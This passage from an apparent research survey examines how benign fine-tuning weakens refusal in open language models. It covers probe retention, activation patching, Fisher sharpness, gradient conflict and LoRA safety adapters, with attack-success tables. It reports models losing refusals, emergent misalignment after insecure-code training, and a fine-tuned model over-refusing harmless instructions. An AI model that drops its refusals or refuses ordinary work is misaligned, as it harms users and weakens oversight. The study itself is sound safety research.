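At the template's last token, by contrast, median retention was 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. At its old threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusal had weakened, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. It flagged no harmless requests in any version.

Fine-tuning moved harmful requests towards the harmless side and left harmless requests where they were. Where refusal had weakened, the gap between the two groups' mean scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured retention of 0.38, though medians need not match exactly. The groups still barely overlapped, with an AUROC of at least 0.981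 in every version, so a new threshold could separate them well.

The table gives harmful compliance and retention for each model.

| Model | Compliance, aligned | Compliance, weakened | Versions with weakened refusal | Retention at template, kept | Retention at template, weakened | Retention at request, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 9 of 15 | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 |
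| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 9 of 15 | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 9 of 15 | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 4 of 15 | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 10 of 15 | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 7 of 15 | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 |
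| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 9 of 15 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 9 of 15 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | 9 of 9 | none | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | 9 of 9 | none | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 |

Within each model, every version with weakened refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every version that kept refusal intact. The gap was sometimes tiny (0.45 against 0.46 in OLMo-2-13B), so the correlation is more informative than the split into two groups. The Spearman correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87 across all 138 versions and ranged from −0.93 to −0.69 within single models.

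The 138 versions are not independent, since they come from eight models and five datasets. The instruction datasets usually weakened refusal and the exam-style ones usually didn't, so low retention might simply be a mark of training on general instructions, but two findings count against this. GSM8K did weaken refusal in OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points, and those runs had the lowest retention of any LoRA runs (0.20 to 0.23). The three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, whose compliance rates differed so widely, differed only in seed, and their retention fell from 0.51 to 0.48 to 0.37 as compliance rose.

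However, the same retention can accompany different increases in compliance in different models. In Gemma-3-12B, retention fell to between 0.42 and 0.50 in five runs where compliance rose by at most 8 points. In Qwen3-32B, it was 0.57 or more in runs where compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Retention can rank the fine-tuned versions of one model, but it can't predict a compliance rate for a new model.

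Depending on the model, the versions with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so the weakening does not come only from the last layers' choice of a first word.

### Individual requests

A request for instructions on robbing a bank shows the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. To track individual requests, Cao and colleagues rescaled the probe's score so that 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the bank request scored 1.02 in the aligned model, which refused it. After training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model began a numbered plan for the robbery. At the request's last token, the frozen probe still placed the request on the harmful side after both kinds of training.

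The study follows three more requests through the same Alpaca training:

| Request | Score at request's last token | Score at template's last token | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses in a stock phrase |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Advises against it |

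A lower score at the template's last token makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. The model declined the request about bacteria at a score of 0.30 but answered the one about the bank at 0.52.

The pattern also holds on average. In the versions with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests still scored 0.95.

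The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which requests it would answer after fine-tuning, with a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.68 depending on the model. The fine-tuned model's scores reached 0.70 to 0.96. Fine-tuning therefore did more than release requests that the aligned model had almost answered already. It shifted some requests' scores much more than others', for reasons that can't be determined from the aligned model's score.

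### Other explanations for the pattern

A frozen probe can lose separation for reasons unrelated to refusal, and a harmfulness probe may be detecting something other than harm. The table shows median retention under several variations of the test.

| Test | Request, weakened | Request, kept | Template, weakened | Template, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
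| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs with equal word counts | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| *XSTest* prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers, and the model computes the first token of each answer at the template's last token, so the hidden state there should change regardless of the training data. To measure this general effect, the researchers trained a control probe to detect whether a request was longer than usual, a property unrelated to harm. This probe also lost separation at the template's last token, even where refusal held. But the harmfulness probe lost less than the length probe where refusal held and more where refusal weakened. It also ranked the versions with weakened refusal below the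 others in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only two. General change at this token therefore does not explain why harmfulness scores track refusal.

In the versions with weakened refusal, a new probe raises retention from 0.38 to 0.67, recovering a little under half of the loss. The recovered information is still present in the model but no longer lies along the old direction. The rest of the loss is a loss of separation that a new linear probe cannot recover.

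Request length does not explain the result at the request's last token. When the researchers compared 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts, the results barely changed.

The evidence from *XSTest* is weaker. Its safe and unsafe prompts are worded similarly, and retention at the template's last token fell only to 0.80 where refusal had weakened. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, median retention was slightly higher in the versions with weakened refusal than in the others. This may be because the template's last token doesn't distinguish harm from the appearance of harm very well in the first place. On *OR-Bench*'s harder prompts, which are harmless but look harmful, the aligned models' probes flagged 47% to 83% as harmful at the template's last token but only 1% to 6% at the request's last token.

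This suggests that the probe at the template's last token measures something close to the model's inclination to refuse, although the researchers trained it to detect harm. The drop in its scores when refusals drop is then less surprising. The scores at the request's last token don't drop with refusals, which is more informative.

That result is also weaker for requests from unfamiliar collections. The researchers took harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and ordinary ones from two collections of everyday requests. Where refusal had weakened, the distinction between harmful and ordinary requests was not fully intact. Retention at the request's last token was 0.84, though AUROC fell by at most 0.07. With the old threshold, the probe at that token flagged only 27% to 51% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, even in the aligned models. A monitor built on this probe could keep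 working after benign fine-tuning and still miss most harmful requests of a new kind, unless its developers chose a better threshold.

The attention and MLP modules' own outputs gave similar results. Median retention was lowest, at 0.37, in the MLP outputs at the template's last token. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs write most of the refusal signal. Module outputs also lost some separation at the request's last token, but only in OLMo-2-13B after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

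The result also holds for the two directions from earlier sections. Median retention along the aligned model's refusal direction was 0.88 where refusal held and 0.43 where it weakened. Along the model's harmfulness direction, the median was 1.01 in both groups.

### Training on harmful examples

Benign data might leave the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact because they never teach it to answer a harmful request. Training on harmful requests with compliant answers is a harder test. The result is similar at the request's last token, where *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that such training barely changes the harmfulness signal.

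Lee and colleagues tested frozen probes at the template's last token after training on a small number of harmful examples had removed nearly all refusals in six models. The probes mostly kept ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, but the old threshold usually failed to separate them. In some cases its accuracy on 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests was 33%, the score a probe would get by calling every request harmless. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further from their original values (Spearman −0.80).

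The ranking that survives fine-tuning is weak evidence about safety training, because base models separate the same requests almost as well as aligned models do. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the ranking, since the frozen probes outperformed the word-counting classifier in 67 of 72 tests.

A new threshold also recovered only part of the lost accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose the threshold using harmless requests and tested it on requests that were new to the probe. The average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests rose from 60% to 71%; guessing would give 50%.

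### Restoring refusal with clean hidden states

The same study also tested whether the damaged model could still refuse if its hidden states were right. The method is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same harmful request.
2. At one chosen layer, replace the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original model's, for every token of the request and template.
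3. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers compute the next token.
4. Add that token to both models' sequences, and repeat the replacement for each new token of the answer.

If the layers after the patch produce a refusal, fine-tuning's changes to those layers have not destroyed the ability to refuse. We learn little from patching the last layer, because the model computes almost nothing after it. The earliest layer at which the patch works is more informative.

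In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the effect appeared suddenly. A patch at layer 12 left refusal at 5% or less, while a patch at layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%, compared with 92% to 96% in the original model. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first measured layer where a patch produces at least half the refusal rate of a last-layer patch. With the largest amount of harmful data they used, this depth ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the network across the six models. Patching in hidden states from an unrelated harmless request had almost no effect, so hidden states from an undamaged model restore refusal only if they carry information about the harmful request.

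The layers above the transition could therefore still turn the right hidden states into a refusal, even with their fine-tuned weights. But the depth of the transition depends on how the model was damaged. When the researchers froze Llama's lower 18 layers, fine-tuning still removed refusals, and the transition moved up to layer 27 or 28.

Replacing the whole hidden state restores thousands of numbers, not just the component along the refusal direction, so the researchers also tried adding the original model's refusal direction back to the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised refusal to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original model had refused.

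In another test, they took the difference between the original and fine-tuned hidden states for each request, found the single direction that captured most of those differences, and restored only the part along it. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model and layer | Refusal with full state restored | Refusal with one direction restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 of 32 | 93% | 0% |
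| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 of 48 | 85% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 of 40 | 100% | 100% |

In OLMo-2-13B, fine-tuning seems to have removed refusal by changing the hidden states along roughly one direction. In Llama, the change that affects refusal either is spread over more directions or lies along one that varies too little to dominate the differences. Each row comes from a single training run, so other runs could give different results.

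### Whether the change causes the lost refusals

Benign fine-tuning lowers the harmfulness score at the template's last token and weakens refusal, but Cao and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. The same weight changes could produce both. The score falls earlier in training than compliance rises, but this is weak evidence of a cause because the researchers always chose the model's most probable next token. With that method, the probability of a refusal can drop a long way before any answer changes, while a probe would register the drop immediately.

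*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest causal evidence for benign data. The researchers took a model that had received extra safety training and fully fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. They then replaced its hidden state with the one from before fine-tuning, one layer at a time and only at the position where the model begins its answer, and measured how far the best refusal token scored above the best compliant one. Patching the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, and patching earlier layers restored less. But a final-layer patch would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage began, because after that layer the model only rescales the hidden state and converts it into token scores. The test also measured only the first token of the answer.

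In their measurements, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers after benign fine-tuning, but those of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. *DataShield* (2026) likewise finds that benign fine-tuning raises a model's overall compliance. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations, and both results fit a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness better than a complete loss of the tendency to refuse. Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to reverse the damage, so the model had little to relearn.

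The experiment suggested at the end of the previous section, which resets only the component along the refusal direction, would be a better causal test. Researchers would need to reset it at the template's last token in middle layers, so that the change could affect later layers, then let the model write full answers. They would also need to repeat the test with random directions. If refusals returned without a rise in over-refusal, the lower score would be a cause of the lost refusals. If they didn't, the cause could still lie along other directions at the same token, as the harmful fine-tunes of Llama suggest, or in the information that later layers get from the rest of the request.

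## Why some adapters weaken refusal and others strengthen it

After benign fine-tuning, a model can usually still recognise harmful requests but refuses fewer of them. But some adapters leave refusal intact, and adapters trained on refusals can make an unsafe model much safer. Researchers have looked for explanations in the training data, the weights that refusal is most sensitive to, other skills that share parts of the model with refusal, and how much the training method can change the model.

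### Instruction data and exam-style data

The type of dataset predicts fairly well how an adapter affects refusal. Cao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for seven chat models and used a 10-point rise in harmful compliance as the threshold for weakened refusal. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 percentage points. Compliance also rose in the other nine runs on these instruction datasets, by 2 to 10 points. Training on MedQA never weakened refusal by this measure, and training on GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B.

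With only two exam-style datasets, it is hard to say which difference matters. Alpaca contains requests for many kinds of help, and every example trains the model to give it, while GSM8K contains only maths problems. The answers also differ in form and length. The questions alone do not explain the rise, since Fraser and colleagues found a much smaller one when Llama had written the answers itself. Exam-style data are not always safe. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, training on GSM8K lowered one model's harmfulness on one set of prompts and raised it on another.

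*DataShield*, a method for screening training data, offers a more specific explanation. It starts from harmful requests that each have a compliant answer and a refusal, averages the hidden states over each answer's tokens, and computes a compliance direction:

v = mean for compliant answers − mean for refusals

It then scores every benign training example by how far it shifts along v. To choose a layer, it divides the variance between the two groups of answers by the total variance along v. If the variance is 8 between the groups and 2 within them, the layer scores 8/10, or 0.8.

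In tests on three Llama and Qwen models with Alpaca and Dolly, training on high-scoring examples damaged safety most, while training on low-scoring ones largely preserved it. Open-ended questions were more likely to weaken refusal, and their answers tended to be longer. This fits the difference between Alpaca and GSM8K. However, the compliant answers used to compute v are also harmful, so v may partly reflect harmful content. Longer answers also give the model more tokens to learn from, which could cause some of the damage regardless of content. But GSM8K's worked solutions also run to several steps, so length can't be the whole explanation.

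A separate method, also called *DataShield*, combines safety directions from three models. It either removes risky examples or excludes only the risky passages of their answers from the training loss. Both methods assume that some parts of a benign dataset do much more damage than others.

### Gradient conflict

Guo and colleagues tested a strong form of this assumption: that a few outlying examples cause the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. They attribute this view to He and colleagues (2024) and Guan and colleagues (2025), among others. They place a 2025 analysis by Hsiung and colleagues, on the similarity between alignment data and fine-tuning data, in the same line of work.

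A small training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the new examples. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on refusals, the step changes that loss by about

−η(g · g′)

With g = (2, 1) and g′ = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, so the gradients conflict and the loss on refusals rises by η. Learning the new task therefore makes refusals less likely.

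If conflicting outliers were the main cause, fine-tuning on the examples with the least conflict should preserve refusal. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, which they chose either at random or as the least conflicting according to two published ranking methods. They also tested versions of the model with extra safety training. The table gives attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts with an answer that GPT-4o mini judged unsafe:

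| Model before fine-tuning | Random examples | Least conflict, He method | Least conflict, Guan method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Attack success was above 52% in every case, so the damage does not require a few outliers. But choosing low-conflict examples lowered attack success by up to 29 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the damage as comparable. In one case, low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones. The rankings are also relative, so even the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples, which are still helpful answers to instructions, may all conflict with refusal to some extent.

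### Fisher information and the routing account

Guo and colleagues propose instead that safety training builds a route from the model's representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts the last part of that route. Their evidence comes from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in the weights.

For each harmful request i, let gᵢ be the gradient of a refusal's log-probability with respect to one module's weights. The Fisher matrix averages over N requests:

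F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For a small weight change δ, δᵀFδ is the average squared change in the refusal's log-probability. The largest eigenvalue of F, which the study calls sharpness, sets the size of this change in the most sensitive direction. Suppose two requests have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). F then has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A weight change of 0.1 gives an average squared change of 0.045 along the first axis and 0.005 along the second. The first axis is the most sensitive direction, and its eigenvalue is 90% of the sum of the two.

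In the original model, this share averaged 49% for refusals and 27% for answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. Refusal therefore depends more on a few directions in weight space than answering science questions does. The extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised that sharpness by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's MLP down matrix, while the middle layers became even flatter. As a control, the researchers trained a model on SciQ and fine-tuned it on the same 100 examples. Its sharpness for science answers rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

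The rise in sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. For a single token with probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's own score is 1 − p. If p falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the square of this derivative grows by a factor of 11. Training that makes refusals nearly certain will lower sharpness for the same reason. This effect doesn't explain why only the last layers became sharper, so the location of the increase may still be informative.

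However, adapters can weaken refusal without changing late MLP weights. Cao and colleagues' adapters did so with every MLP weight frozen, and in five of their eight models the change in hidden states was visible by the middle of the network. The late MLPs may have been responding to inputs that earlier attention adapters had changed.

Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss and so should help if sharpness makes refusal fragile. After 100 examples, it lowered attack success from 75.4% to 63.3% in the original Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. After 5,000 examples, it barely helped Llama and was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen.

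Refusal was easy to restore, as the routing account predicts. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 safety examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256. Guo and colleagues argue that the model must have kept its safety knowledge, because a fixed phrase adds none. But a model could follow an apology with a refusal without using anything it had recognised about the request.

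Sharpness and gradient conflict are also compatible explanations. The change in a refusal's log-probability depends on the length of its gradient, the size of the update, and the angle between the gradient and the update. Sharpness reflects the gradient's length and conflict reflects the angle, so even a very sharp direction is harmless if the update has no component along it.

### Drift back towards the base model

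Base models rarely refuse, so fine-tuning could weaken refusal by partly reversing post-training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) hypothesizes that models lose safety because early training sets a persistent direction and later fine-tuning on harmless data moves the model back along it.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on programming answers containing either secure code or code with hidden security flaws. They computed the direction from the base model's mean hidden state to the chat model's, then compared it with the chat model's shift during fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was −0.75 to −0.80 for both kinds of code and for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so all four fine-tuned chat models had moved back towards the base model.

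This is consistent with reversion, but reversion is a poor explanation for differences between adapters. If very different training produces almost the same movement, that movement can't determine which models stop refusing. The direction also includes everything else that post-training changed, such as the chat format. Drake and Eberstadt trained without the chat template, which they would expect to push the model this way anyway.

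### An adapter for truthfulness

An adapter can also weaken refusal by changing a skill that uses some of the same parts of the model. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for Llama-3-8B on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, then applied its effect in reverse to make the model more truthful. At the strongest setting, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but attack success on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. At a mild setting, accuracy was 15.6% and attack success was 2.2%, so the large loss of refusal required a stronger setting.

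To find a cause, the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of a wrong and a right answer. A head's score is

C = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, C is 0.4, which means the head supports the wrong answer. Comparing refusals with harmful answers in a similar way identified heads that support refusal. Many heads supported both wrong answers and refusals, and the reversed adapter made the refusal heads less active.

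Attack success rose when the researchers suppressed 20 of the shared heads in the original model, but they strengthened other heads at the same time, so the shared heads may not account for the whole effect. The relation between truthfulness and refusal also varies. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, ablating the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing and also lowered its truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA.

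Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal in the same way, by suppressing heads that produce wrong answers. But they found little weakening under LoRA. After they trained an adapter on commonsense questions, attack success on AdvBench rose only from 0.8% to 2.9%.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and rank

Full fine-tuning usually does more damage. In Cao and colleagues' study, it raised harmful compliance more than LoRA did in both models where they tried it. Guo and colleagues found an even larger gap with Alpaca. The table also includes accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

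| Model and training | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 examples did not measurably raise attack success above the original rates of 6.2% in Llama and 7.3% in Qwen. With 5,000 examples, Llama lost much of its refusal under LoRA too, so a low rank slows the damage but does not prevent it.

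Part of the gap may come from the training recipe, since the two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes. The fully fine-tuned Llama had also lost much of its general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But LoRA can preserve refusal better even when it learns the task better. In Mahmoud and colleagues' commonsense training, LoRA reached 80.8% on the task and full fine-tuning only 59.2%, while attack success on AdvBench was 2.9% after LoRA and 9.2% after full fine-tuning.

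The effect of rank on lost refusals is less clear, because Cao and colleagues used only rank 16 and Guo and colleagues only rank 32. Drake and Eberstadt compared ranks, but they measured emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on flawed code leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rate of these harmful answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter had the lower rate, because it had not learned the task. Rank and learning rate together determine how far an adapter trains, so comparing ranks at one learning rate can mislead.

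The same study measured how far its LoRA models moved along the refusal direction, over five seeds. The chat model moved 5.3 units away from refusal after training on secure code, but only 2.4 after training on insecure code. The base model moved towards refusal in both cases. The study doesn't report these figures for full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differ. It measured the hidden states on answers to general questions, so the figures don't indicate how often the model would refuse a harmful request.

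### New features or old ones

An adapter could weaken refusal by adding features the model never had or by changing how strongly it uses existing ones. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, looked for new features in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. He trained adapters on Alpaca at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, subtracted the original model's hidden states from the adapted model's, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. He then compared the autoencoders' features with an existing collection from the base model.

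More than 99% of the new autoencoders' features had a cosine below 0.3 with every feature in that collection, and the average best match was about 0.07. The paper presents this as evidence that adapters create partly new structure, and gives the expected value for random vectors as about zero. But zero is the average for one random pair, while each feature's score is its best match among 16,384 candidates. In Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, a random vector's best match among that many would be about 0.067, close to the observed average. The features could be new, or the autoencoders could have left most of their directions close to their random starting values.

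The existing autoencoders also reconstructed the differences very poorly, but they had been trained on whole hidden states, which look quite different. The most useful result is that a higher rank did not produce a larger overall change in a late layer, where the average size of the change was between 321 and 345 at every rank.

Drake and Eberstadt found better evidence of reuse, although again for misalignment. A classifier could already detect their misalignment direction in the base model. LoRA training on insecure code concentrated weight changes along that direction at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. The concentration did not appear along a second misalignment direction, which they built without a fine-tuned model, so it may be specific to the first. For refusal, the closest evidence is still Galichin and colleagues' finding that safety training in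 Gemma-2-2B mostly changed the conditions under which existing features became active. No comparable study has followed those features through benign fine-tuning.

### Adapters that install refusal

Adapters can also strengthen refusal. Training a model to reason often makes it less safe, and safety training afterwards often makes it worse at reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to avoid this loss in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-one adapters on the MLPs.

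Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe on StrongREJECT prompts, according to Llama Guard 3. Full fine-tuning lowered scores in mathematics, science and programming, while LoRA kept them close to the original. A few scores dropped slightly, such as the 14B model's in programming, and the 7B model improved. The researchers did not test jailbreaks. They measured only safety and reasoning, so a model that also refused harmless requests could still have scored well.

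In the 14B model, rank-one adapters gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning. Adapters on the MLP up matrices alone worked at least as well as adapters on the whole MLP, and those on the down matrices alone worked worse. An adapter therefore doesn't need to write directly to the residual stream to install refusal. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 was enough, while adapting early or late layers gave a poorer balance. This fits poorly with the view that refusal is mainly in the last layers, although the poorer balance could come from damage to reasoning rather than a failure to install refusal.

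### The low-rank argument

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain these results by the number of directions each skill needs. The ablation and addition experiments suggest that refusal may depend on very few. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) supports this with a rank-one change to the weights that strengthens refusal without fine-tuning. By contrast, when the 14B model was fully fine-tuned on refusals, the changes to most of its weight matrices had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so they probably altered much that had nothing to do with refusal.

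The paper illustrates the argument with a linear model that already performs an old task and then learns a new one. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions, but inputs for the new task also contain faint noise along the old task's directions. The correct output for that noise is zero, so full fine-tuning eventually removes the weights that perform the old task. A rank-r update has limited capacity, which goes first to the new task, where the errors are largest. Only the remaining capacity erases the old task.

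Let k be the rank that the new task needs, d_new and d_old the stable ranks of the two tasks, and C the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Then

loss on the new task ≥ C(1 − r/d_new)

and, if r is at least k,

loss on the old task ≤ C(r − k)/d_old, plus a small term

Suppose the new task needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, which leaves an excess of 3. The bound is then about 2.5% of C if the old task's stable rank is 118.5, the highest value in the paper's simulations, and about 19% if it is 15.5. A low-rank adapter should therefore work best when the new skill is simple and the old one is complex.

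The researchers checked this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on refusals and testing it on simpler language tasks, and LoRA no longer gave a good balance. They suggest that following instructions needs fewer dimensions than reasoning does, but they did not measure the dimensions of either skill, and this model was also much smaller. Larger instruction models do not fit the explanation well.

### Safety adapters for ordinary chat models

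Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, and also tried mixing 12,000 general examples into the data for full fine-tuning. Attack success here is the rate on a set of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems:

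| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
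| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA made both models much safer with little loss of capability, although neither is a reasoning model. In Mistral-7B, attack success fell from 56.7% to 7.2%, while the MMLU score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%. LoRA was less effective when trained with preference optimisation instead of written refusals, lowering Qwen's attack success rate only to 29.4%.

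The fully fine-tuned Llama's MMLU score of 9.3% is well below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers rather than forgotten the facts. Mou and colleagues read its answers and found that it often refused harmless instructions. The main comparison doesn't include an over-refusal rate, so we can't tell from it how far LoRA avoided the same problem.

The researchers attribute LoRA's advantage to orthogonality between the weight update and the original weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it. The researchers calculated the cosine between each of the original matrix's eight most important input directions and each of the update's top eight. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in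 a subspace that hardly interferes with the model's other abilities.

Random directions would also pass this test, because the largest of 64 random cosines in 4,096 dimensions is usually about 0.04. Eight directions also capture only a small part of what a large matrix does, and no update can be orthogonal to every direction a full-rank matrix responds to. Interference depends on whether ordinary requests activate the adapter, and the cosines don't measure that directly.

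Two other results are more convincing. Compared with full fine-tuning on refusals, LoRA changed the hidden states less on harmless instructions and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. Adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original matrix than the safety adapter did, and they damaged general abilities more.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that safety has no separable subspace in the weights. Even if the original safety training shares its directions with many other skills, an adapter may still be able to add refusals through a few directions that the model uses little.

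Developers could then add safety in stages. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama on new kinds of jailbreak in three rounds, attack success fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point. Every round used safety data, so the experiment does not show whether the added refusals would remain after later training on a dataset like Alpaca.

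## Restoring refusal by editing the update or the weights

A developer whose fine-tuned model refuses too little can train it again on safety examples, but that takes data and computing time, and the model may lose some of its new skill. If the model was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, the update is a known matrix, so the developer can instead edit it to remove the part that weakens refusal and keep the part that does the task. The developer can also leave the update alone and change the model's weights so that harmful requests activate the refusal direction more strongly. Both kinds of edit require finding the part of a weight matrix that matters for refusal.

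### Alignment subspaces and refusal directions

The refusal direction r comes from a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and it has passed tests of its effect on refusal. Many methods for editing adapters use no requests at all. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's version from the aligned model's:

V = W_aligned − W_base

V is everything that post-training changed in that matrix. The vectors that V can produce as outputs form the "alignment subspace".

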